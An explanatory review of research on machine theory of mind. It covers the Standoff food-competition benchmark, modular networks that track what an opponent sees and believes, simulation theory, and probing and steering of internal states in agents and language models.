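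The researchers also sorted the trials without an opponent into these nine groups, according to what an opponent would have believed. The best choice in all of those trials is the large treat. There are therefore 18 kinds of trial, averaging about 2,613 trials each.

### An opponent that finds the large treat by mistake

Cases are hardest when the opponent is wrong about the small treat and has never seen the large one. The paper illustrates Standoff with one of these cases. The box numbers below are added for illustration.

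| Event | Does the opponent see it? | Large treat | Small treat | Where the opponent thinks the small treat is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large treat goes into a box | No | Box 2 | Not yet placed | It has seen no treat |
| The small treat goes into a box | Yes | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 4 |
| The treats change places | No | Box 4 | Box 2 | Box 4 |

The opponent knows only about the small treat and thinks it is in box 4, so it goes there and finds the large treat instead. The player should therefore take the small treat from box 2.

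A simple rule is to take the large treat whenever the opponent has never seen it. In this case, a player following the rule goes to box 4, loses to the opponent and gets nothing. The rule works without the swap, because the opponent then goes to box 4 for the small treat and leaves the large one in box 2. It also works if only the small treat moves, say to box 1, because the opponent goes to an empty box.

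A player that followed the rule would be right in only 65.5% of all the trials in which the opponent is wrong about the small treat and has never seen the large one. In the other 34.5%, the opponent reaches the large treat by accident.

This case also separates uninformed from misinformed opponents, which the original chimpanzee experiments could not do. Suppose the treats end up in the same boxes but the opponent saw none of the events. It goes to the nearest box, say box 3, so the player can safely take the large treat from box 4. A misinformed opponent doesn't know where the large treat is either, but it calls for a different choice, so the player needs to work out where each opponent will look.

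A better rule would work in every trial. The player finds the box where the opponent last saw the best treat it knows about, or the nearest box if the opponent has seen no treats, and takes the larger treat from the other boxes. As with ToMnet, a critic could still call this a rule about places, but to follow it the player must keep a record of where the opponent last saw a treat.

The player might still label each event "seen" or "unseen" without tracking which opponent saw it, a possibility Michelson and colleagues raised in 2022. They proposed trials in which several opponents see different events and the environment then releases only one opponent. This resembles the chimpanzee experiment in which a newcomer replaced the dominant animal that had watched. The 2024 experiments used one opponent at a time, so they did not test whether the player tracks opponents separately.

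### Training on every kind of trial

The 2024 network was a convolutional LSTM with the same kinds of layers as the Tartu agents. Unlike ToMnet, it had no special part for representing other agents.

The training was supervised. The network received five frames showing the player's surroundings from above, ending just before the agents set off. Separate layers of each frame marked features such as opaque cells, the opponent and the two treats. The network then chose one of the five boxes, and the correct answer was the box with the best treat that the opponent would leave free. It never had to walk to a box. It also never saw where the opponent went, so it could learn how opponents behave only from which boxes counted as correct.

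In the first experiment, the researchers trained networks on all the trials without an opponent, all the trials with one, or both sets together. Each network trained on 5,000 batches of 256 examples, or 1.28 million in total, which is enough to go through every trial in the combined set about 27 times.

Every network reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trial it had trained on. The researchers ran this experiment to show that the network could learn the task, and they had no reason to expect it to find general rules. With so much repetition, a network could do well either by learning many rules for particular situations or by keeping track of beliefs, and accuracy alone doesn't show which it did.

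Some of the difficulty was unrelated to the opponent. Networks trained without an opponent only had to find the large treat, and nine of their ten lowest-scoring tasks began with the two treats swapping places. For networks trained with an opponent, the hardest tasks also included a second swap that returned both treats to their original places.

### Training on a single kind of trial

In the second experiment, the researchers trained each network on only one of the 18 kinds of trial. The networks again learned that kind well, but they often did badly on the others.

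Unexpectedly, most networks trained on one kind of trial without an opponent did poorly on other kinds without an opponent. The large treat is the right choice in all of these trials, so the networks could not have failed by misjudging a rival's beliefs. They had probably learned to find the treat after some sequences of events but not after others. For example, a network that has seen few double swaps may lose track of the treat when it moves twice.

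Poor transfer in this experiment therefore isn't clear evidence of a problem with theory of mind. A network may identify the right treat and still choose the wrong box because it has lost track of the treat. A chimpanzee in the original test could not make this mistake, because the food stayed in view.

Transfer between two kinds of trial also depended on the direction. For example, if a network trained on one kind scored 90% on a second, and a network trained on the second scored 60% on the first, the asymmetry for that pair would be 30 percentage points. The researchers took such differences as a sign that the order in which a network meets the kinds of trial could matter.

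The clearest asymmetries involved trials with no opponent, where one would have been wrong about the small treat and unaware of the large one. Networks trained on these trials did unusually well on several other kinds, including trials with an opponent that was wrong about the large treat. This group had only 1,740 trials, fewer than average, but they tended to include more swaps. The matching trials with an opponent had exactly the same swaps, but networks trained on them did not transfer in the same way. The researchers could not explain the difference.

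The networks that transferred best were trained without an opponent, and they may have learned nothing about opponents. In their training, the large treat was always the right choice, and the many swaps gave them plenty of practice in following it. The large treat is also always right when an opponent has a false belief about it, so a network that had learned only to follow that treat would do well against such an opponent while ignoring the opponent completely. In the matching group with an opponent, the small treat is right about a third of the time, so a network trained there may learn something less useful for the other kinds.

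### A comparison with the chimpanzees

Michelson and colleagues also looked for a pattern they saw in the 2001 chimpanzee results. The chimpanzees had taken into account what their rivals knew when there was one piece of food, but not reliably when there were two.

The researchers reasoned that mixed beliefs might be harder for networks too. An opponent with mixed beliefs might, for example, be informed about one treat and uninformed about the other, instead of informed about both. If networks resembled the chimpanzees, those trained on mixed beliefs should do better on matching beliefs than those trained on matching beliefs would do on mixed ones.

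The results went in the opposite direction. With an opponent present, networks trained on matching beliefs transferred to mixed beliefs better than networks trained on mixed beliefs transferred to matching ones, by an average of 10.2 percentage points. But the standard deviation across pairs was 21.3 points, about twice the average, so in some pairs the networks trained on mixed beliefs may well have transferred better.

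This is weak evidence that networks and chimpanzees handle beliefs differently. The chimpanzees did not train on one kind of rival and then face another, so their results don't measure transfer. The dominants' shadowing may also have given the subordinates a practical reason to ignore what their rivals had seen.

### Training in the way proposed for animals

The third experiment is the closest to the three-stage protocol that Penn and Povinelli designed for animals. The researchers gave the network the equivalent of the first two stages by training it on all the trials without an opponent and the trials where an opponent was right about both treats. They then tested it on new situations.

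This training included every sequence of events without an opponent, so the network had practised finding the large treat after each one. Unfamiliar swaps are therefore a much less likely explanation for failure here than in the second experiment.

The network still did badly against uninformed and misinformed opponents. The researchers also made eight other training sets, each containing all the trials without an opponent plus those for one of the other belief combinations. Accuracy was generally close to perfect when the best choice was the same size of treat as in training, and low when it was different.

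We would expect this pattern from a network that had learned a short rule: take the large treat if there is no opponent, and the small one if there is. The rule is right in every trial of the animal-style training and against any opponent that knows where the large treat is, but it is always wrong against an opponent with a false belief about the large treat. When the opponent is wrong about the small treat and has never seen the large one, the rule is right in only 34.5% of trials, those where the opponent reaches the large treat by accident.

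That last group was difficult for networks trained on any other kind. Even a network that remembered perfectly what was in each box would score only 65.5% by always taking the large treat and 34.5% by always taking the small one. To do better, it must also compare where the opponent will go with where the large treat is now.

The researchers tried one broader training set, which included opponents that were informed, misinformed or uninformed about both treats, and the corresponding trials without an opponent. A network trained on this set had seen correct answers for all three states of belief, but never an opponent with different states for the two treats. It did well on the kinds of trial it had trained on, and its success elsewhere still depended largely on whether the best size was familiar. This is better evidence that what the network learned was limited. However, the training left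 out the trials without an opponent for the other six combinations, so the network may also have lost track of treats in some of them.

### Results from reinforcement learning

All of these results come from supervised learning, although Standoff also supports reinforcement learning. In their 2022 paper, its designers recommend making the large treat worth more than n times as much as the small one when there are n boxes. Otherwise, an agent that isn't sure where the large treat is may do well enough by always taking the small one.

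Suppose there are five boxes, no opponent, and a small treat worth 1. If the large treat is worth 3, an agent that opens a box at random earns (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8 on average, which is less than it would earn by always taking the small treat. If the large treat is worth 6, a random choice earns (6 + 1)/5 = 1.4 on average, which is more. The designers also suggest a small penalty for opening an empty box, which lowers the average reward for guessing.

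The 2022 paper does not establish how difficult the tasks are for trained agents. In *Theory of Mind*, a short summary of doctoral research, Michelson (2023) reported that standard reinforcement-learning methods succeeded on a preparatory navigation task in Standoff, but none performed consistently on the tasks that measure theory of mind. The summary gives no scores, so we cannot tell whether the agents misjudged the opponent, forgot where the treats were or failed to learn from the rewards. The 2024 benchmark results and the group's 2025 follow-up both come from supervised learning.

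*Recreation of Theory of Mind experiment done on chimpanzees*, an informal project on GitHub, shows how a reinforcement-learning agent can avoid dealing with a rival's beliefs altogether. It uses a simpler grid with two pieces of food and a scripted dominant. The dominant always took the visible piece when a barrier hid the other from it, and chose at random when there was no barrier. The agent earned 1 point for food that the dominant had not gone for, lost 1 point if both reached the same piece, and lost 0.1 points at every step.

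An agent trained only on the version without a barrier learned to wait, see which way the dominant was heading and take the other piece of food. It then also succeeded in the version with a barrier. The agent was only watching where the dominant went, and the researchers say that it has no theory of mind, although its results alone might suggest that it understood what the dominant could see. The head start in the chimpanzee experiments and the curtains in Standoff both prevent the strategy of waiting to see where the dominant goes.

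### Were the networks bound to fail?

Michelson and colleagues think their network mostly picked up "shallow mechanical patterns" and did not learn to draw sound inferences or act on them. The third experiment supports this as a description of what the networks learned. The networks' errors depended on which size of treat had been the correct choice in training, whereas a network that worked out where the opponent would go should have been able to change its choice when the opponent's beliefs changed.

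The animal-style training may not have given the network a fair chance to learn anything better than the short rule about sizes. Every opponent in that training ended up knowing where both treats were, so the rule was never wrong and tracking beliefs would not have helped. The network also could not have learned that an opponent who misses a swap goes to the wrong box, because it had no examples of such an opponent and never saw any opponent move. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda acknowledge this gap in a follow-up, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, and add a training set that includes simple cases of uninformed opponents.

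Unlike an adult chimpanzee, a network with random starting weights begins the test with no experience of rivals. Its failure shows that it has no built-in expectation that what rivals see affects what they do. The failure is much weaker evidence about whether a network could learn this from suitable experience and apply it to new cases.

The 2024 paper reports results only for the convolutional LSTM, which was small and had no training outside Standoff. According to the follow-up, earlier work on Standoff had found the same problem with several types of network, which scored above 95% on familiar tasks but struggled with new ones. This makes it less likely that the result is due to one choice of design, but a larger network, or one that had already learned about agents in other settings, might still generalise differently.

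The researchers trained three networks for each condition, starting from different random weights, and reported the average. In the second experiment, the three scores usually varied little, with an average standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. Three runs are therefore enough to establish the large differences between near-perfect and very low accuracy, but they are weaker evidence for smaller differences, such as the 10.2-point asymmetry between matching and mixed beliefs.

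The one exception was the networks trained only with fully informed opponents. Their scores had a standard deviation of 24 points when they faced an opponent that was right about the large treat and wrong about the small one. Scores of 100%, 100% and 49%, for example, would vary by about that much, and their average would describe none of the three networks well. The best choice in both kinds of trial is the small treat, so these networks had apparently learned to find it in different ways, some of which worked better after unfamiliar swaps.

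Apart from the training set with all nine belief combinations, none in the experiments covered more than three. A useful next test would train on every combination but hold back the trials in which the opponent reaches the large treat by mistake. In those trials, a network that had learned which size to take against each kind of opponent would go for the large treat and lose it. A network that predicted where the opponent was going would take the small treat, even though the large one had always been right in training against an opponent with those beliefs.

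## Which step of the reasoning fails to carry over to new cases?

To do well against an opponent that has missed something, the player in Standoff has to see where the treats go, notice when a wall blocks the opponent's view, work out where the opponent thinks the treats are, predict which box it will choose, and pick the best box left. Michelson and colleagues tested these steps separately in their 2025 follow-up and found that noticing when the opponent could not see carried over worst to new cases. When a trained network handled only that step and correct hand-written rules handled the others, the player chose the right box in just 40–52% of the hardest new cases.

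### A player built from modules

The 2024 networks learned the whole task at once, so a wrong choice could come from a failure at any step. The follow-up divides the player into modules, each of which does one job and passes its result on. There are four main jobs, and each has one module for the player and another for the opponent:

- The treat module finds the box in which each treat appears at each of five time steps.
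- The vision module works out whether anything blocks the agent's view at each step.
- The belief module combines these results into a final belief about where each treat is, or records that the agent never saw it.
- The decision module chooses a box.

Another module detects whether there is an opponent. The modules for the opponent predict its choice, and the player's decision module uses that prediction to avoid a box the player would lose.

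The researchers first wrote rules for every module. The belief rule gives a sighting at time step t a weight of e²ᵗ, so each sighting counts about 7.4 times as much as one a step earlier, and the latest outweighs all the earlier ones together. With these rules, the player was right in every trial, so if it fails after the researchers replace one module, the replacement must be the cause.

The rules use probabilities, so a network in the middle of them can be trained. For example, the player estimates how likely its opponent is to contest the large treat by multiplying two probabilities. If the treat is in box 1 with probability 0.9 and the opponent will go there with probability 0.8, the result is 0.72. A small change in either number changes the result slightly, so the training error can pass back through the rules to the network. But that error comes only from the final choice of box, and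 the network is never given the correct answer for its own step. ToMnet, by contrast, learned to predict beliefs from the agents' own reports of them.

### One trial through the modules

In the paper's example trial, the small treat goes into a box while a wall blocks the opponent's view. The opponent then sees the large treat go into another box but does not see it move to the leftmost box. The table shows what each module should output, with box numbers added for illustration.

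| Module | For the player | For the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | Small in box 4, large in box 3, large in box 1 | The same |
| Vision | Clear, clear, clear | Blocked, clear, blocked |
| Belief | Small in box 4, large in box 1 | Small never seen, large in box 3 |
| Decision | Box 1 | Box 3 |

The opponent does not know where the small treat is and is wrong about where the large one is. It goes to box 3, which is now empty, so the player can take the large treat from box 1.

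Suppose the opponent's vision module wrongly outputs "clear" at every step. The later modules all work correctly, but given this wrong input, the opponent's belief module places the large treat in box 1, the predicted choice becomes box 1, and the player settles for the small treat in box 4.

If the vision module outputs "blocked" at every step instead, the opponent appears to have seen no treats. Such an opponent goes to box 2 by default, so the player takes the large treat from box 1. This choice is right but made for the wrong reason, so the player's accuracy can overstate how well an individual module works.

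### Replacing one module with noise

The researchers sorted the trials into four sets. The first two match the first two stages of the protocol Penn and Povinelli proposed for animals, and the complex set contains the novel cases of the third stage.

| Set | What the opponent knows |
|---|---|
| Solo | There is no opponent |
| Informed | It knows where both treats are |
| Simple | It has not seen the large treat or any swap, and either knows where the small treat is or has seen neither |
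| Complex | Every other combination, including all false beliefs |

They then made eight faulty players, each with one module's outputs replaced by random ones. When the player's own decision module was random, the player was right 20% of the time, as expected by chance with five boxes. Random outputs from the modules that track treats for the player, or from its belief module, lowered accuracy about as much. Random outputs from the opponent's vision, belief or decision module did not lower accuracy in solo trials, where there is no opponent to predict.

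When the opponent was informed, a player that guessed at random whether the opponent was present was right half the time. Whenever it failed to detect the opponent, it went for the large treat and lost it. In complex trials, losing the vision module did the most damage of any of the opponent's modules.

These results show that the player needs every module, but they don't show which jobs are hard to learn, since a network might learn an essential job easily.

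### Replacing one module with a trained network

The next experiment replaced the random outputs with a small neural network. The first training set contained only solo trials, the second added informed trials, the third added simple trials, and the fourth contained all four kinds.

The researchers trained twenty networks for each condition, each on about 4.1 million examples, and kept the three with the lowest error on trials held back from the training set. The results therefore show what the networks can do when learning goes well, and a typical run might do worse. The selection did not use the test sets, so it did not directly favour networks that generalised.

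| Trained module | How it did on new kinds of trial |
|---|---|
| Player's treat module | Close to perfect, even after narrow training |
| Player's vision module | Close to perfect, even after narrow training |
| Player's belief module | Only 88% |
| Opponent's treat module | Carried over to complex trials after training that included simple ones |
| Opponent's belief module | Carried over to complex trials after training that included simple ones |
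| Opponent's vision module | 40–52% on complex trials |

The fair baseline for the last score is 50%, rather than the 20% that a player would get by choosing boxes at random. The right choice is always one of the two treats, and with rules in the other modules the player knows where both are, so it could score 50% by picking one of them at random. The trained vision module gave it little or no useful information about which treat to take.

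After training on informed and simple trials, the opponent's belief module generalised surprisingly well to the complex set, where false beliefs appeared for the first time. A network that has learned to rely on the latest clear sighting can handle an opponent that saw a treat go into one box but missed its move to another. It needs no special rule for false beliefs, provided another module correctly supplies what the opponent saw. In this player, inferring beliefs from what the opponent saw generalised more easily than judging whether the opponent could see, which psychologists class as the simpler ability.

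The player's own belief module only tracks the treats, so its shortfall can't have anything to do with the opponent's mind. Michelson and colleagues found its 88% result surprisingly low because the solo trials contained the same patterns of swaps. They suggest that a network surrounded by hand-written rules is hard to train. The same difficulty may explain some of the losses in other modules.

The low vision score may also not measure generalisation alone. When the training included all four kinds of trial, all but one module scored above 98% on held-back trials. The exception was labelled "perception-op", apparently another name for the opponent's vision module, and none of its networks fully learned all four kinds. If this is the same module, it had trouble learning the task even from relevant examples. The paper appeared at a workshop that accepted work in progress (ToM Workshop, *Workshop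 on Theory-of-Mind*, 2025), and a fuller version could settle the point.

### Why seeing for the opponent is hard to learn here

The vision module only has to determine whether a wall blocks the opponent's view. The hand-written rule does this by checking a few fixed cells, without the geometry a chimpanzee needs. The network fails even at this easier judgement, so the cause is probably what its training rewards.

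In solo trials, the module's output doesn't affect the player's choice, so the module can't learn from these trials. In informed trials, the module can output "clear" at every step and the player will always be right, even if the opponent missed something. For example, the large treat might move from box 2 to box 5 and back while the wall is up. The opponent still thinks it is in box 2 and is right by luck. Philosophers call such beliefs Gettier cases. The researchers plan to separate them from informed beliefs because children find them harder than false beliefs at some ages and easier at others.

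The simple trials require the module to detect the wall, but they may also teach it a shortcut. In these trials, an opponent that misses the large treat's placement also misses every swap. The module receives all five time steps together, so it could learn that a blocked view at one step predicts a blocked view at others. That pattern doesn't hold in complex trials, where an opponent may see a treat placed and then miss its move. Inspecting the trained module's output at each step would show whether it had learned this shortcut.

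The comparison with the player's own vision module is also less fair than it seems. The player always has a clear view in this experiment, so its module can succeed by giving the same answer every time, while the opponent's module has to distinguish two cases. The results support the conclusion that a network does not learn to track an opponent's view when that view rarely matters in training. This is narrower than Michelson and colleagues' conclusion that taking another's visual perspective is a core challenge for theory of mind.

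### Predicting others by simulating them

A network that handles its own side of the task well might do better by reusing what it has learned there to predict its opponent. This idea comes from simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. For example, a traveller can predict how a friend will react to a cancelled flight by imagining that her own flight was cancelled. The rival view, theory-theory, holds that she applies general knowledge about how people behave, such as that delays make them angry.

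The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates modern simulation theory to two 1986 articles by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, and notes that Gordon traces the idea to David Hume's and Adam Smith's work on sympathy. One argument for the theory is that young children understand other minds before they seem capable of forming a theory about them. Supporters also point to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. The goggles test draws on a similar idea, because an ape that passes it has used its own experience of a barrier to predict someone else's behavior.

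Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already built simulation into learning agents. In their coin game, two agents share an eight-by-eight grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent has a goal colour that its partner doesn't know. Both agents receive the same reward:

R = a² + b² − c²

Here a and b are the numbers of coins the pair collects in the two goal colours, and c is the number in the remaining colour. Eight coins split evenly between the goal colours earn 32, whereas four in one goal colour, two in the other and two in the remaining colour earn 16. An agent therefore benefits from working out its partner's goal colour.

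Each agent has a network that chooses moves from the state of the board, its own goal and its estimate of its partner's goal. The agent improves that estimate by running the same network from the partner's position and looking for the goal that would have made the partner's last move most likely. For example, if the network would step towards a cyan coin with probability 0.7 when its goal is cyan, but only 0.1 when its goal is orange, then seeing the partner take that step shifts the estimate towards cyan. These agents clearly outscored both agents with no model of their partner and agents that learned to predict their partner's moves without reusing their own policy.

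Both agents in the coin game see the whole board, so an agent can take its partner's place by swapping the two positions in its input. It never has to work out what its partner has missed. In Standoff, a player that simulated its opponent using everything the player had seen would conclude that the opponent knew everything the player knew. Simulation can turn what an opponent has seen into a prediction, but the player must first work out what the opponent has seen, and the trained vision module failed at that step.

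### Sharing what the player has learned

In the final experiment, Michelson and colleagues trained the player's and opponent's modules for the same job together, and compared three arrangements. Split modules had separate weights. Shared modules used one set of weights, which learned from both sides of the task. Detached modules also used one set, but it learned only from the player's own experience before being applied to the opponent. The detached arrangement is closest to simulation theory, because the player's model of its opponent's reasoning comes entirely from practising its own.

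Sharing weights helped little or not at all, although the researchers had expected it to help. Neither shared nor detached weights improved generalisation for the treat or belief modules. Shared weights slightly improved it for the decision modules and for all the modules trained together, but no arrangement did consistently well on complex trials.

The researchers point out that the opponent often misses events but the player never does, so the player is never uncertain where the treats are. A belief network trained on the player's experience always receives the input "clear". It is therefore never trained to form a belief after a blocked view, which it must do for a misinformed opponent.

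To provide that practice, the researchers hid random time steps from the player during training. The chance of hiding a step rose from zero to 50% by the middle of training, and each trial used five patterns of hidden steps. In the trial described earlier, a pattern that hides the last event makes the player believe, as the opponent does, that the large treat is still in box 3. Another pattern might leave the player with the correct belief that the treat is in box 1. A combiner module merges the five beliefs, giving more weight to the confident ones, so that the player can choose one box.

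This masking helped the shared treat modules but did not consistently help the others. It also sometimes stopped networks from fully learning their training set, which the researchers had expected because the masked trials are ambiguous.

Another obstacle is that the player and the opponent should treat a hidden step differently. The opponent assumes that nothing moved while it couldn't see. The player is trained to find the treat's real location, so it does better to allow for a move it may have missed. The hand-written belief rule therefore sets uncertainty to 0.3 for the player and 0 for the opponent, and one shared network can't match both versions exactly. A player that simulates its opponent by working out what it would believe itself would then underestimate the opponent's confidence.

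These results do not rule out better ways to use first-person experience. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* recommends simulating others with one's own thinking when there is no evidence about them. A player meeting its first misinformed opponent is in this situation. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks*, also mention role reversal, in which the player trades places with its opponent. The player could then learn what it is like to go to an empty box because it did not see the treat being moved.

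### Other networks and other lessons

The networks in the modular study were small. The belief network had 35 inputs, one layer of 16 units and 6 outputs, with fewer than 700 adjustable numbers in total. None of the networks had the step-by-step memory of the LSTM used in 2024. Michelson and colleagues think recurrent networks, which have such a memory, or transformers, the kind used in today's language models, would probably generalise better over sequences of events.

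The learning signal may matter as much as the size. The researchers imagine an opponent that tells the player when a prediction was wrong and what the opponent actually believed. They also suggest training a module to predict the opponent's observed behaviour, which would test theory-theory. Either method would give the opponent's modules more direct feedback than the player's final choice does. The training was again supervised, so it is also unknown how the modules would perform under reinforcement learning.

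The hand-built structure limits how far the results apply to ordinary networks. The researchers could easily locate the failure because they had decided in advance which numbers would represent the opponent's view and which would represent its beliefs. A network trained without these divisions might solve the task through different steps, or work out what the opponent sees and believes in a single step. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), a proposal also inspired by simulation theory, raises a related difficulty with methods that train language-model agents to represent themselves and others more similarly. Those methods depend on correctly identifying the unlabelled representations of self and other in the network's internal activity.

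## How could one tell a perspective representation from a visibility cue inside a network?

With a network, unlike a chimpanzee, a researcher can choose everything it meets in training, read its internal activity, and change that activity to see whether its choices change. Researchers have done this with an agent that plays a puzzle game and with language models, and changing an internal state often changed behaviour as predicted. Nobody appears to have tried it on a network trained on the full food competition task, so it remains unclear whether any such network represents what its rival sees.

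### Why high scores prove little

Aru and colleagues argue that the way networks are trained can lead them to learn shortcuts. Researchers can train a program to play Go by having it play Go, but no task exercises only theory of mind, so they choose tasks that they think people solve by considering other minds. Training rewards any method that scores well, so if a simpler rule scores just as well, the network may learn that rule instead.

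Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for five kinds of task, including the geometric rules open to the Tartu agent and ToMnet. In games where two players choose whether to cooperate, a player can do well by copying its partner's last move, without predicting the partner. They doubt that harder tasks alone would solve the problem. Even Hanabi, a card game about giving good hints, contains regularities that a network could exploit.

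Aru and colleagues claim only that the networks might have used these shortcuts. They note that adults also use shortcuts when distracted, so using one doesn't show that a network or a person lacks theory of mind. But because shortcuts are possible, a high score doesn't settle whether a network has theory of mind, and they conclude that researchers should look inside the networks. They recommend finding the component that seems to represent the other agent and removing it. If the network still succeeds, it was probably using a shortcut, or it did not need that component.

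### What a network allows

A gridworld agent's only experience is its training, so researchers can leave one kind of barrier out of that training, or train two agents that differ only in whether their training included it. They can also freeze the weights and run thousands of tests without the agent learning from them. Language models don't allow the same control, because their training text probably includes many descriptions of false-belief tests.

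These advantages make four tests possible. The table shows the expected result of each test if the network represents what its rival sees, and if it responds to a visibility cue instead.

| Test | Perspective representation | Visibility cue |
|---|---|---|
| New barriers | Choices stay right when a different barrier hides the food | Choices go wrong when the familiar cue no longer goes with being seen |
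| Goggles test | The agent takes food behind the barrier that blocked its own view | The agent treats both barriers alike |
| Linear probe | One probe reads "the rival sees the food" across different cues | A probe trained on one cue fails on another |
| Changing the internal state | The choice changes whichever cue is present | The choice changes for one cue only, or not at all |

### New barriers, same facts about sight

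The first test could simply add a wall to the Tartu room. An agent that relies on the dominant's direction would stay away even from food that the wall hides from the dominant. Linsley, Zhou and colleagues made a similar change to photographs in *The 3D-PC* (2024), a benchmark for image-recognition networks. They placed a green camera and a red ball in realistic three-dimensional scenes and asked whether the camera could "see" the ball. Twenty people answered correctly 86.82% of the time on average. The researchers also trained linear probes on the activity of more than 300 networks, and the best reached 53.82%, compared with 50% for guessing. Commercial models of the time, such as ChatGPT4, did no better.

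The researchers then fine-tuned the networks, training them further on this task, and four reached human accuracy. To find out how, the researchers built new scenes in which the camera and the ball moved past an object, so that it blocked the line between them and then no longer did. The best network scored 66% on these scenes and people scored 87%, although only three people took this version.

The abstract says that the networks dropped "back to chance", although the best of them scored 66%. That score is little evidence that any of them had learned to judge lines of sight, because it was the highest of many on a test of 100 images. If all 317 fine-tuned networks had taken the test and guessed independently between two equally common answers, one would expect the highest score to be about 64%.

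A network can also fail on new scenes because it doesn't recognise the objects in them. Linsley and colleagues checked this by mapping which parts of each image most affected the network's answer. The maps highlighted the camera and the ball, so the networks had found the right objects but still misjudged whether the camera could see the ball. The researchers conclude that the networks relied on the objects' size and location, but could not work out exactly how.

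Gridworlds make this test harder to interpret when the barrier is completely new. In the Tartu simulator, the network receives a separate map for each kind of object. If hedges never appear in training, the hedge map contains only zeros, and the connections from it keep their random starting values. A hedge in the test then adds noise to the network's calculations. The agent cannot know that hedges block sight, so its failure would not be evidence about perspective-taking. The trainer has to let the agent learn that hedges block sight without letting it learn how rivals behave near them.

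### A goggles test for an agent

The goggles test in apes solves this problem by giving the animal its own experience of a barrier. A researcher could do the same with an agent by first training it to compete with a dominant in rooms with ordinary walls. The agent would also spend time alone in rooms with red and blue screens, where it could see food through the red screens but not the blue ones. In the test, a dominant would stand behind a screen for the first time. An agent that applies its own experience to the rival should take the food when the screen is blue and leave it when the screen is red. The Tartu simulator's walls and water could serve as the blue and red screens, because the network could learn which of the two hides things from its map of the cells in view.

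The agent might also favour blue screens for some reason unrelated to sight, such as having found more food near them. To check, the researcher can add trials where the screen stands to one side and the dominant has an open view. Suppose the agent takes the food in 80% of trials with a blue screen in the way and 20% with a red one, but in 10% of trials with either colour to one side. The effect of sight is then

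(80 − 20) − (10 − 10) = 60 percentage points

If a preference for blue fully explained the behaviour, the difference between the colours would be about as large in the side trials, and the result would be close to zero. The researcher should also make the blue screen the clear one for half the agents.

Failure would be harder to interpret than success. Nothing in the agent's training requires it to connect its own view with its rival's, so it might represent both and still link what it learned about the screens only to its own view. In the modular study, using weights trained on the player's own experience did not reliably help it predict its opponent. Success would not answer Lurz's objection, since the agent might have learned which screens leave a line of gaze open. But it would show that the agent was not relying on a rule learned from watching rivals behind those screens.

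### What a linear probe can and cannot show

Whether the dominant can see the food can be calculated from the positions and directions in the network's input, so any layer that combines them may make the answer easier for a probe to decode, even if the network never uses it. A layer with random weights can do this to some extent. A probe trained on many examples can also learn part of the calculation itself, in which case its accuracy is partly due to the probe rather than the network.

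*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows how to control for this. It studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. The agent had no built-in model for predicting the results of its moves, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

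Researchers trained probes to read two facts about each square of the board from the agent's internal activity: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could do little computation of its own. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board, so the agent had computed something about its future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

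For a food competition agent, the most useful control would be to train the probe on some cues and test it on others. For example, it could be trained to detect "the rival sees the food" in trials with walls, then tested on trials where the rival turns its back. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of how language models represent a speaker's intentions, applies a similar control to wording by leaving out one phrasing at a time and matching the surface features of the examples. If the probe transfers, the network probably represents something common to both cues, but if it fails, the network may represent walls and turned backs separately.

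Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang gave the language model Mistral-7B short stories about characters with true or false beliefs. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Probes on some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, could tell with over 80% accuracy whether a statement matched Noor's belief. But when the researchers pushed the model's activity in the direction these probes had found, the model's answers hardly changed.

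### Changing the state and watching the choice

To find out whether a network uses a state, a researcher can change the state and leave the input alone. Bush and colleagues did this with their Sokoban agent. For each square, they took the probe's weights for a particular answer, such as "never step here", and added them to the agent's activity for that square:

g′ = g + w

where g is the original activity, w is the probe's weights and g′ is the new activity. They designed 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers tried to make it plan the long one instead, and counted a success only if it then solved the level that way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with weights from untrained, random probes.

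| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes sometimes worked, so disturbing the short route in almost any way may be enough to send the agent along the long one. Their results varied widely from probe to probe, with a standard deviation of up to about 38 percentage points, so a researcher who tried only one could easily have been misled. The trained probes did much better on average for both kinds of route.

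In a food competition, changing an agent's internal state from "the rival sees the food" to "the rival does not see the food" should make the agent go and eat. But changing a state that means only "this food is dangerous" would have the same effect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) deals with a similar problem, since it changes language models' estimates of the hidden state of a process, and those estimates overlap with the models' predictions of the next word. To separate the two, the study also made changes that left the implied prediction as it was, and these still had a distinctive effect inside the models.

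A food competition agent would need some situations where it should approach food that the other agent can see, rather than avoid it. For example, it might sometimes meet a partner instead of a rival and earn a reward only if both reach the food. Switching its internal state from "seen" to "not seen" should then make it approach the food when it faces a rival and give it up when it faces a partner. Switching off a danger signal would make it more willing to approach in both cases.

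### Beliefs inside language models

Zhu and colleagues had more success with a direction that separated the character's belief from the facts. Shifting Mistral-7B's activity along it raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, while random directions made no difference. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, but the model answered both versions of the same story correctly in 58% of cases, up from 31%, so it had become better at distinguishing them.

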